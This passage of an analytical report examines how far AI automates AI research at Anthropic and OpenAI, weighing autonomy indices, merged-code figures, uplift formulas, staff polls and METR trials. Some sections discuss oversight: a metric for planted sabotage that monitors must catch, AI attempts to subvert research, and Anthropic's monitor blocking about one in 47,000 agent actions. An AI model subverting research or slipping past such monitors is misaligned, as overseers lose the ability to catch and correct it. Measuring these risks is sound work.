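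Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This measures adoption, like OpenAI's agent-workdays, and isn't equivalent to 30,000 extra workers. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in a later Anthropic study spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 included waiting agents and the same proportion applied, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment. The number also doesn't show how long a typical job takes or whether anybody uses the result.

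### What the 26% measures

The index mainly measures adoption, because it describes how Anthropic divides its work between Claude and people. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on a slower pace. A rule that researchers must approve every experiment could immediately move much of the work from AL4 back to AL3 without making Claude any less capable.

The 26% figure is also better evidence of capability than a count of agents or running hours, because a task is at AL4 only if Claude completes most of it and the person in charge approves the output.

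The index can also understate capability. Staff may supervise Claude closely because a mistake in a large training run is expensive, or because they haven't noticed that the newest model needs less help. On the other hand, the evidence comes from tasks that people chose to hand over, as with OpenAI's success rates, and from a company whose staff know Claude unusually well. A less practised team using the same model might have a much lower share at AL4.

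The index doesn't compare the work with how it would have gone without AI, so it doesn't measure impact. Epoch's descriptions of the levels use the word "speed" only once, at AL2. From AL3 upwards, the descriptions cover only who does what. A task can therefore rise from AL2 to AL4 and still take just as long, if checking uses up the time saved.

### When AI leads 26 of 100 tasks

Suppose the invented laboratory has 100 tasks, and AI now leads 26 of them. The most human time this could save is all the time people used to spend on those 26 tasks, assuming their results are as good as before and the other 74 tasks take just as long.

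If the 26 tasks are mostly chores, such as summarising logs and updating graphs, they might have taken only 10% of the staff's time, so the laboratory can save at most that much. If they include the long debugging sessions that used to take weeks, they might have taken 40%.

| Share of human time before AI | Largest saving | Most work per human hour | The same if supervision takes a quarter of the old time |
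|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 times as much | 1.08 times |
| 26% | 26% | 1.35 times | 1.24 times |
| 40% | 40% | 1.67 times | 1.43 times |

If the tasks that Claude leads used to take a share h of human time, and supervising Claude on them takes a fraction v of that time, output per hour of human time is multiplied by 1 / (1 − h(1 − v)). The same "26 of 100 tasks" can therefore mean a gain of 8% or 67%, depending on h and v, which the index doesn't include.

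AL4 includes supervision by definition, so the "largest saving" column can't be achieved in practice. Supervision at Anthropic is substantial. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI) rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that reading everything from these sessions could take some teams more than half the working week.

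The table leaves out the tasks that AI doesn't lead, and those may matter more. Suppose 64 other tasks are at AL3, and they used to take 60% of the staff's time but now take a quarter less. That saves 15% of all human time, which is more than AI could save on 26 chores. In this case, someone who looked only at the AL4 figure would miss most of the benefit.

AI could also lead 26 of 100 tasks and save no time, if those 26 are extra work like the dashboards and tests that can inflate AI's share of the code. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. The objection is right about impact, but it seems too harsh overall, because the fraction is useful for judging how much human supervision remains.

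### Epoch's list of tasks

How informative a share of tasks is depends on which tasks are on the list. Economists who study automation usually start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is too vague for measuring the automation of AI research. The first task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does.

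Epoch AI therefore proposed a version of O*NET for AI R&D alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. Category 4, "Run", for example, starts with something ready to run, such as a benchmark with its software, and ends with a set of results. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping released models available to users. Each subcategory contains tasks, such as noticing a problem in a training run and restoring the run to health.

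The list also draws on a literature review and earlier work on how researchers spend their time. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a previous Epoch study, sorted researchers' tasks into six broad areas, including communication and studying other people's work. When the interviewers asked about automation, all the participants concentrated on software engineering, and a fixed list makes the other areas harder to overlook.

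Epoch split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also divided work more finely where it requires "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at this. By that rule, the team that wanted fewer refusals would count its final decision as a separate task, and the other four tasks could reach AL4 even if that one did not.

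Epoch rated how far it thought current AI automates each task, and admits that these ratings are quite subjective. Anthropic improved on this by applying the same scale to its own work records. OpenAI used Epoch's task list, but not its scale, to sort what its agents do.

Epoch hopes that a better version of this measure could give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but it sees two difficulties. First, nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up dramatically, and some may never need automating. For instance, AIs doing research may not need to write memos for one another if they can share what they know in other ways. Second, future AI might make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

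### Fourteen other metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of measurements in March 2026, six months before Anthropic's index. They wanted to track how far automation has gone and how it affects both the pace of AI progress and people's ability to understand and control the research. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving people better tools and more time.

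Ten of the 14 metrics provide information about the extent of automation, and most of those also provide information about its effects. The other four concern only oversight.

| Metric | Extent of automation | Effects | What Anthropic or OpenAI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's results on R&D tests | Yes | Progress | Both publish results |
| 2. Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Yes | Progress, oversight | Anthropic has compared agents with people, without mixed teams |
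| 3. Tests of whether monitors catch planted sabotage | No | Oversight | Not in their September releases |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | No | Oversight | Both publish results |
| 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Yes | Progress | OpenAI publishes a related measure |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Yes | Progress, oversight | Anthropic surveys staff; OpenAI reports a general impression |
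| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Yes | Oversight | Not in their September releases |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Yes | Oversight | Anthropic, in part |
| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | No | Oversight | Anthropic has reviewed some past bugs |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | No | Oversight | Anthropic gives the share of actions it blocks |
| 11. Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Yes | Progress, oversight | Anthropic, in part |
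| 12. Uses of computing power | Yes | None | Both, in part |
| 13. Computing as a share of R&D spending | Yes | None | Not in their September releases |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Yes | Oversight | Not in their September releases |

An "effect" in this table isn't always an impact in the strict sense. Metric 2 can estimate impact through trials, and metric 6 through staff's own reports. Metric 5 can show that progress is speeding up, but not whether AI, new chips or a new idea is responsible.

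OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* comes close to reporting metric 5. It shows how OpenAI's models have improved over the years at predicting the next token in text they weren't trained on. Calculating Chan and colleagues' metric would also require knowing how much computing power each model needed to reach its score.

Metric 11 is hard to interpret in a growing company. Chan and colleagues treat a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation. Anthropic's technical teams kept growing, but iXBT reports that junior people made up 9% of its new technical staff in June 2026, down from 27% in January 2025. This could be because Claude does what junior engineers used to do. But the company was also growing fast and changing its structure, and Anthropic doesn't claim that AI was the only cause.

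Anthropic has given figures for metric 12 for one week in July. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the computing power for R&D that AI drives. Chan and colleagues worry that automation will speed up capabilities more than safety, so the higher 12% share is mildly encouraging. But it measures only an input, and Raj reports Anthropic's own caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

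Anthropic's oversight figures have a similar weakness. An automatic monitor checks all of the agents' actions on the platform before they take effect. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people look at about 50.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely catches them when they do. Metric 3 would help distinguish these, because it measures how much deliberately planted sabotage the monitor catches. Park's summary lists detection rates for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to fool the monitor among what outsiders would need in order to check Anthropic's claims.

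Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, since none is reliable alone. A laboratory would have good reason to worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions (metric 7) while the defects in its work increased (metric 9), but a rise in metric 7 alone might only mean that AI had become a better adviser. Some metrics are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report those confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals.

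## If engineers merge eight times as much code, how much faster does research go?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This figure compares output with AI to output from before AI agents, so it looks more like a measurement of impact than Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the work, which doesn't measure how much more work gets done.

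In the introduction to its essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic gives the eightfold increase in merged code as its only example of AI speeding up AI development. It doesn't warn until the body of the essay that the figure overstates the productivity gain, so someone who reads only the introduction could easily conclude that research at Anthropic now goes eight times as fast.

The two passages also describe the number differently. The introduction compares what engineers ship "on average" with 2021–2025, while the body compares the "typical" engineer with 2024. The average can rise much more than the typical engineer's output. Suppose ten engineers each merge 100 lines a day. Later, nine of them merge 300 and the tenth, who runs agents all night, merges 5,300. The average has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer's output has tripled.

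AI probably caused most of the increase. Merged code per engineer stayed flat for four years, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. It is hard to think of another change at Anthropic that would explain the increase and its timing. It is harder to tell how much the extra code speeds up research.

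### Amdahl's law

By Amdahl's law, if one part of a job took a share p of the time and now goes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, such as planning, reading and interpreting results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 hours, so she works 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding becomes instant, the work still takes 20 hours, so a coding agent can at most double her speed. If coding were only a fifth of her job, the limit would be 1.25 times her original speed.

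The rest of the job can also grow. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. If review added five hours to the researcher's 20 hours of other work, even instant coding would make her only 1.6 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, in which each project needs the same amount of code and of everything else. A researcher who completes twice as many projects then writes twice as much code. If coding was half the job, code output could at most double under this assumption, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Either researchers now use much more code per project and benefit from it, or most of the extra code doesn't help research. Probably both are partly true, and people who disagree about the eightfold figure mostly disagree about the proportions.

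### Kwa's formula

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from the eightfold figure. He says that the conclusions are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

Kwa defines an uplift of X to mean that AI is as useful as making every researcher X times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. He calls this "serial" uplift, to distinguish it from having X times as many researchers. Speeding up researchers helps more than adding the same multiple of them, because a larger team needs more coordination and some steps can't begin until others have finished.

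He starts with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for how two inputs combine:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, the uplift is

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The exponent equals the time share because Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same rule for money. A sensible buyer shifts spending between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. At that point, 1% more of an input that takes half the budget raises output by 0.5%.

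Kwa's 2.83 is higher than Amdahl's limit of 2 because his formula lets extra code replace other work. For example, a researcher who can't decide between three designs for an experiment could spend an afternoon thinking it over or have an agent build all three. Building all three takes more code and less thought per finding, but Amdahl's law assumes that mix is fixed.

How well code can replace other work is uncertain. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, the two inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, and Kwa also tried other values. This is what his results imply for a 40-hour week that used to be half coding:

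| Code and other work are | Speed-up per hour of coding | Hours of coding now | Hours of other work now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| In between (σ = 1) | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same in all three weeks, although the weeks look very different. In each, researchers produce as much code as they would in 160 hours at the old speed. If code and other work are complements, researchers soon have all the code they can use. They would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave most of the week for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The uplift hardly changes because the speed-up is larger when researchers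 have less use for the extra code.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The differences cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (e squared), which is close to 8. If the true rise were a factor of 4.4, the same three cases would still give similar uplifts of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0.

Kwa can also rule out that code and other work are very strong complements. With σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. But this argument assumes that the researchers write only code worth their time. A sceptic can instead argue that code and other work are obviously strong complements, so people who produce eight times as much code must be wasting some of their effort.

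The cancellation works only when we start from the amount of code. If we knew instead that an hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the uplift could be 2.2 with σ = 0.5 or 4.5 with σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers code output to coding speed as a starting point. Coding speed is also hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate it from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff, using a model to judge how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x and covered only tasks the staff had chosen to do with Claude Code.

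### How much of the job was coding?

The result depends much more on β than on σ. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If coding took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, the figure Cognition cited for engineers, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.5. If it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3.

An uplift of exactly 2 corresponds to coding having taken a third of the time. If it took less than that and the agents help with nothing else, Kwa's claim that the uplift is more than 2 is wrong, even if every new line is as valuable as the old ones. Anthropic could presumably estimate the share by asking staff who were there in 2024, but it hasn't published an estimate.

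The eightfold figure covers everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, which builds products as well as models. If the rise was steepest among people who work on apps, research sped up by less than the formula suggests. Kwa acknowledges this but thinks a difference between researchers and the engineers who build their infrastructure would not change his conclusion much.

The definition of a contributor could also shift the average. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average would fall if salespeople started making small changes with Claude and rise if occasional coders stopped. Kwa thinks a large distortion of this kind is unlikely.

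### Wordy code and code that hardly matters

The simple formula treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than a change to a large training run. Kwa therefore also tried a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code, and assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total lines means that low-stakes coding is 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Much of the extra code is then low-stakes, so the uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time, and across that range the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

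AI may need more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. METR's 2025 trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on real programming tasks, provides some evidence of this. Among the ten developers who completed tasks of both kinds, the tasks done with AI added about 1.83 times as many lines. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), and the models were much older than the ones Anthropic used in 2026. Applying it anyway reduces the eightfold rise to 8 / 1.83, or about 4.4. Kwa's version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

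Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. He argues that AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and that newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so wordiness can't explain most of the later increase. If wordiness explained all of the rise to 2.5 and none of the rise after that, useful code would still have grown by a factor of 3.2, which gives an uplift of about 1.8 with the simple formula. But Kwa also points out that researchers who produce this much code may no longer have time to read it, and unread code can become more bloated.

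**Code of little value.** Kwa also considers extra work like the dashboards that can inflate AI's share of the code. His examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. He calls such work "Cadillac tasks", a term he borrows from Tom Cunningham, lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

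Epoch AI points out that engineers using OpenAI's Codex would have built less, or built something different, without AI. Estimating the time they saved from how long their code would have taken to write without AI therefore gives an upper bound. METR (2026) tried to separate time savings from changes in what people build by surveying technical workers about both the speed of their work and its value to them and their team.

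Kwa suggests that future models could use a lower bound on the value of the extra code that agents produce. Suppose an agent lets someone produce in one hour what would have taken 25 hours by hand. The person gives up an hour of other coding to do this, so the result must be worth at least that hour. Each hour's worth of the new code is then at least 1/25, or 4%, as valuable as ordinary code. This bound is so low that most of the extra code could still be nearly worthless, and even then it assumes that people use their time well.

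Kwa thinks that writing code has become more fun with agents and that some researchers may do too much of it. Suppose a researcher now codes for 30 hours a week instead of 20, and produces 5.3 times as much code per hour. Her code output rises eightfold, as in the other examples, but she does half as much other work. The simple formula then gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.5) = 2, instead of 2.83. An outsider who sees only the lines of code can't tell this researcher from one who uses her time well.

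Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree with Kwa, combined these corrections in a comment on a draft. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of real code has grown closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. More broadly, Rush objects that no single metric can show what is going on this early. He thinks Kwa's uplift of 2 is plausible, but that Kwa should not have changed his mind so much because of the eightfold figure.

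This table applies the simple formula to the three estimates of how much useful code has grown:

| Share of time on coding before AI | 8 times the code (no correction) | 4.4 times (corrected for verbosity) | 2.5 times (Rush's example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The uplift may also be higher, because all these numbers assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 becomes 3.22. Anthropic's staff also reported larger gains than Kwa's formula gives, with a median estimate of 4x in a March poll. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

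That estimate is reasonable but less secure than the narrow range for σ suggests. Rush's figure for verbosity is lower than the central estimate from METR's trial, and even with ordinary habits, a team could find that half its extra code is of little use. If coding is half the job, his assumptions give an uplift of 1.6. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with an uplift of anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. It is hard to reconcile with no uplift, since nearly all the additional code would have to be worthless or displace equally valuable work.

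### Adding the chips

Even an uplift of 2.83 wouldn't make the laboratory's research go 2.83 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a formula for this step in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

R&D speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

The two exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that multiplying both researchers' speed and the computing power for experiments by X would multiply the pace of progress by X. If researchers become 2.83 times as fast and computing power stays the same, R&D becomes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. To double the pace of R&D with the same computing power, researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as fast.

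Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment, not measurement. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse, and says the choice makes a pretty big difference. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the 2.83 becomes 2.1 and a doubling requires an uplift of 2.7, while with 0.3 it becomes 1.4 and a doubling requires an uplift of 10.

The rule that exponents equal shares of spending gives a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A labour exponent of one third would turn 2.83 into 1.4, and the laboratory would need an uplift of 8 to double its pace. But the mix of spending has probably changed since then, and a share of training costs isn't a share of all R&D spending.

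The formula also assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips, for example by catching bugs before a large run or testing an idea on a smaller model first. In the invented laboratory whose chips run day and night, faster work added no projects. The truth probably lies between these cases. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour and computing can replace each other from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive. Kwa could largely avoid the equivalent question about code because he knew how much code output had risen, but nobody has published a comparable number for this step.

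Greenblatt then adds a step that Kwa leaves out. He estimates that better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, and AI help for researchers doesn't make those runs larger. An R&D speed-up of 1.77 therefore raises the pace of AI progress by a factor of only ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5. Doubling the pace would require a researcher uplift of about 5.3. The omission matters because Kwa compares his figure of 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which concerns the pace of AI progress.

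According to Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies that a doubling would be harder still, requiring an uplift of around 8. Anthropic doesn't give an exponent in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), but it says it doesn't equate twice as much code per person with twice the rate of progress. It expects that doubling the rate would take "far more than a doubling" of headcount or productivity. Anthropic is therefore much more cautious when it reasons about its safety threshold than when it uses the eightfold figure in the introduction to its essay.

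A laboratory can still speed up its R&D by far more than a factor of 1.77, because it also buys more chips. Kwa assumes that computing power triples every year, which with an exponent of 0.45 raises the effective research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In his example, computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. R&D would then go about 5.1 times as fast, with AI's help to researchers accounting for a factor of only 2 and the additional chips for a factor of 2.5.

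### What would test the conversion

Each step from code to research needs further assumptions:

| Quantity | Factor | Assumptions needed to get there | Data that would test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic counts lines and contributors in the same way in both periods | Counts by team, with medians as well as averages |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | New code is as useful as old code, coding was half the job, researchers divide their time well, and AI doesn't help with other work | Time use before and after AI, and measures of the code's length and usefulness |
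| Overall R&D speed-up | 1.8 | Labour has an exponent of 0.55, and computing power stays the same | Spending on people and chips, and experiments or surveys that vary one of them |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. The share they spent on coding before AI would give β, and the share they spend now would help estimate σ, since coding time in Kwa's three cases ranges from 7 to 33 hours a week. METR has surveyed technical workers about how they divide their time between activities, so this kind of question is practical. To measure verbosity, Anthropic could take samples of its code from 2024 and 2026, remove every line that isn't needed for the code to work, and compare how much is left.

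A randomised trial would measure the uplift without any of these formulas, but such trials have become difficult to run. METR (2026) found that more developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they choose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of developers in its study said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Such a trial misses the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, so it would tend to underestimate the uplift.

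The ideal experiment for estimating the exponents would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of human labour or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If Greenblatt's exponents applied, the answers would be about 46%, 37% and 100% more. But managers asked about twice the researchers would be imagining a larger team rather than a faster one, so their answers would probably understate the exponent for serial uplift, the kind that Kwa and Greenblatt are trying to estimate.

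## Do staff estimates and success stories match measured output?

Anthropic staff have estimated a larger gain from AI than most of the estimates based on merged code. They know things that a line count leaves out, such as whether the code was worth writing. But to estimate the gain, they have to guess how the same week would have gone without AI, and in the one experiment that compared such guesses with measurements, the guesses were badly wrong.

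### Anthropic's poll of 130 employees

In March 2026, 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The company's essay on recursive self-improvement gives the median answer as around 4x. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) explains how the poll worked. (Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company didn't run a new survey for it and described the earlier one in more detail instead.)

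Anthropic ran the poll informally on Slack, asking staff how much AI systems had accelerated their output over the past week, compared with having no access to models. Staff could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, or 20x and above. Anthropic told them to consider only core team projects they would have done with or without AI, and said a quick estimate was fine. Anyone who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview was supposed to skip the question.

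The system card describes the 4x as a geometric mean, which seems more likely than a median. Staff couldn't choose 4x, so the median of the 130 answers could be 4x only if exactly half chose 3x or less and half chose 5x or more. The difference matters because a minority with very high answers can raise a geometric mean. If 100 people had answered 3x and 30 had answered 10x, the geometric mean would be about 4x, but the median would be 3x. Anthropic says the answers varied widely but hasn't published how many people chose each one.

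The respondents were also volunteers rather than a random sample. People excited about a tool are probably more likely to answer a poll about it, and the instruction to skip the question removed the people who had found little use for Mythos Preview.

In the essay, Anthropic expects the true uplift to have been "somewhat lower" than the figure, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant, but it finds the overall claim plausible. Anthropic is more sceptical in the system card. It is highly uncertain about the number and doesn't expect quick reactions to such a question to produce reliable data, especially since many employees now do different kinds of work than they did when models were weaker. It considers the poll more useful for tracking changes over time, which is reasonable as long as the bias stays the same. If people always report twice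 their true gain, a rise from 2x to 4x in their reports still means that the true gain has doubled.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that "4x" could mean several things. It could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or it could mean a serial uplift of 4, with AI as useful as making everyone four times as fast at everything. The second claim is much stronger, and if Greenblatt believed it, he would cut his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3. His own guess for serial uplift was about 1.55x. He is an outsider and had low confidence in the guess, but he thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail were also closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

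Another survey at Anthropic shows how much such answers can depend on how long people think about them. The company asked 18 employees what Mythos Preview could do. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of getting there after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if someone discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened at the previous model's release. Yet according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report based its finding about Claude's capabilities primarily on the answers of 16 staff members.

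### Three success stories

Anthropic's essay also gives examples of what individual employees have done with Claude. In one, from April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the project estimated that a human would have needed four years to do it.

The four-year estimate is plausible. Four years is about 1,000 working days, which allows a day and a quarter for each fix, and finding bugs in other people's code is slow. But Anthropic presents the project as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so Claude didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time.

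The real alternative was to live with the errors or fix the worst of them by hand. Suppose 40 of the 800 bugs caused 90% of the errors. An engineer could have fixed those in 50 days, and the company might have tolerated the rest. Claude would then have saved the engineer 50 days and removed the last 10% of the errors, which is useful but worth much less than four years of an engineer's work. Anthropic doesn't explain how the errors were distributed, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers. Unlike most others, this story does include a measured result. Customers can notice a thousandfold drop in errors, though it improves Anthropic's service and not necessarily its research.

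In the essay's second example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that makes Claude eight to twelve times as fast.

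Anthropic chose this case to illustrate its hardest category of tasks, in which Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026. A company that gives Claude such tasks also loses time when it fails. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours, and Claude either solves it in two hours or fails after two hours, and the person then has to start from scratch. The average time is then 0.76 × 2 + 0.24 × 22 = 6.8 hours, so the average speedup is about 3x, compared with 10x when Claude succeeds. That is still a large gain, but anyone who hears only about the successes will overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

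It is also unclear from the story what the engineer would have done without Claude. The engineer might have undone the upgrade in ten minutes and looked for the cause later. But if thousands of chips would otherwise have stood idle for two days, Claude saved the company far more than an engineer's time.

In the last story, an employee says they "started leaning hard into Claudifying" about a year earlier and had not written any code for about five months. This is a claim about adoption. The employee doesn't mention getting more done, and someone who had become slower could truthfully say the same thing. The quotation is good evidence that at least an enthusiast can do the job without typing code. To its credit, Anthropic also quotes an employee who describes days when "everything breaks" and it becomes unclear what all the work has been for.

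The best evidence about success stories comes from Anthropic, which checked some of its own. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could find exaggerations but not overlooked contributions. Still, these staff were too optimistic even though they had seen the results, and outsiders who read a polished account have even less information.

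### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to measure how AI affected the time developers took to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers each worked on a project they already contributed to, such as jsdom, which recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks done without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it.

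Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers as well as the developers.

The trial was small, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. It also tested only developers working on code they knew very well, who had less to gain from an assistant than newcomers would. The most important limitation is that the tools are old. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with models of about the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour, and today's agents can do tasks that take people many hours. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI slows programmers down in late 2026.

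The error in the developers' own estimates may persist with newer tools. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and an experiment on the same people, so it is hard to tell how large the error is elsewhere. It is also unclear how to adjust Anthropic's 4x figure for this error. The developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true gain would be 2.7x. But the error can also be expressed as 39 percentage points of time saved. Working four times as fast saves 75% of the time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, which is a gain of 1.6x.

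The first result is close to Kwa's central estimate from merged code and the second is close to Greenblatt's guess, but this doesn't confirm either. Kwa thinks the developers misjudged their speed partly because they were inexperienced with AI. Anthropic's staff are experienced with it, so their error may be smaller. But it may instead be larger, because AI now does so much of the work that few of them can remember what a week without it was like.

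### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. It brought back ten of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, who worked on more varied and often less mature projects. Together they did more than 800 tasks. The estimates were more favourable to AI this time:

| When | Who | What METR recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Time per task | 19% longer with AI (2% to 39% longer) |
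| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates of value | Medians of 1.4x to 2x |
| February–April 2026 | The same workers | Their own estimates of speed | Median of 3x |

Both newer experimental estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and others held back tasks. One developer explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same issue might take 20 hours by hand.

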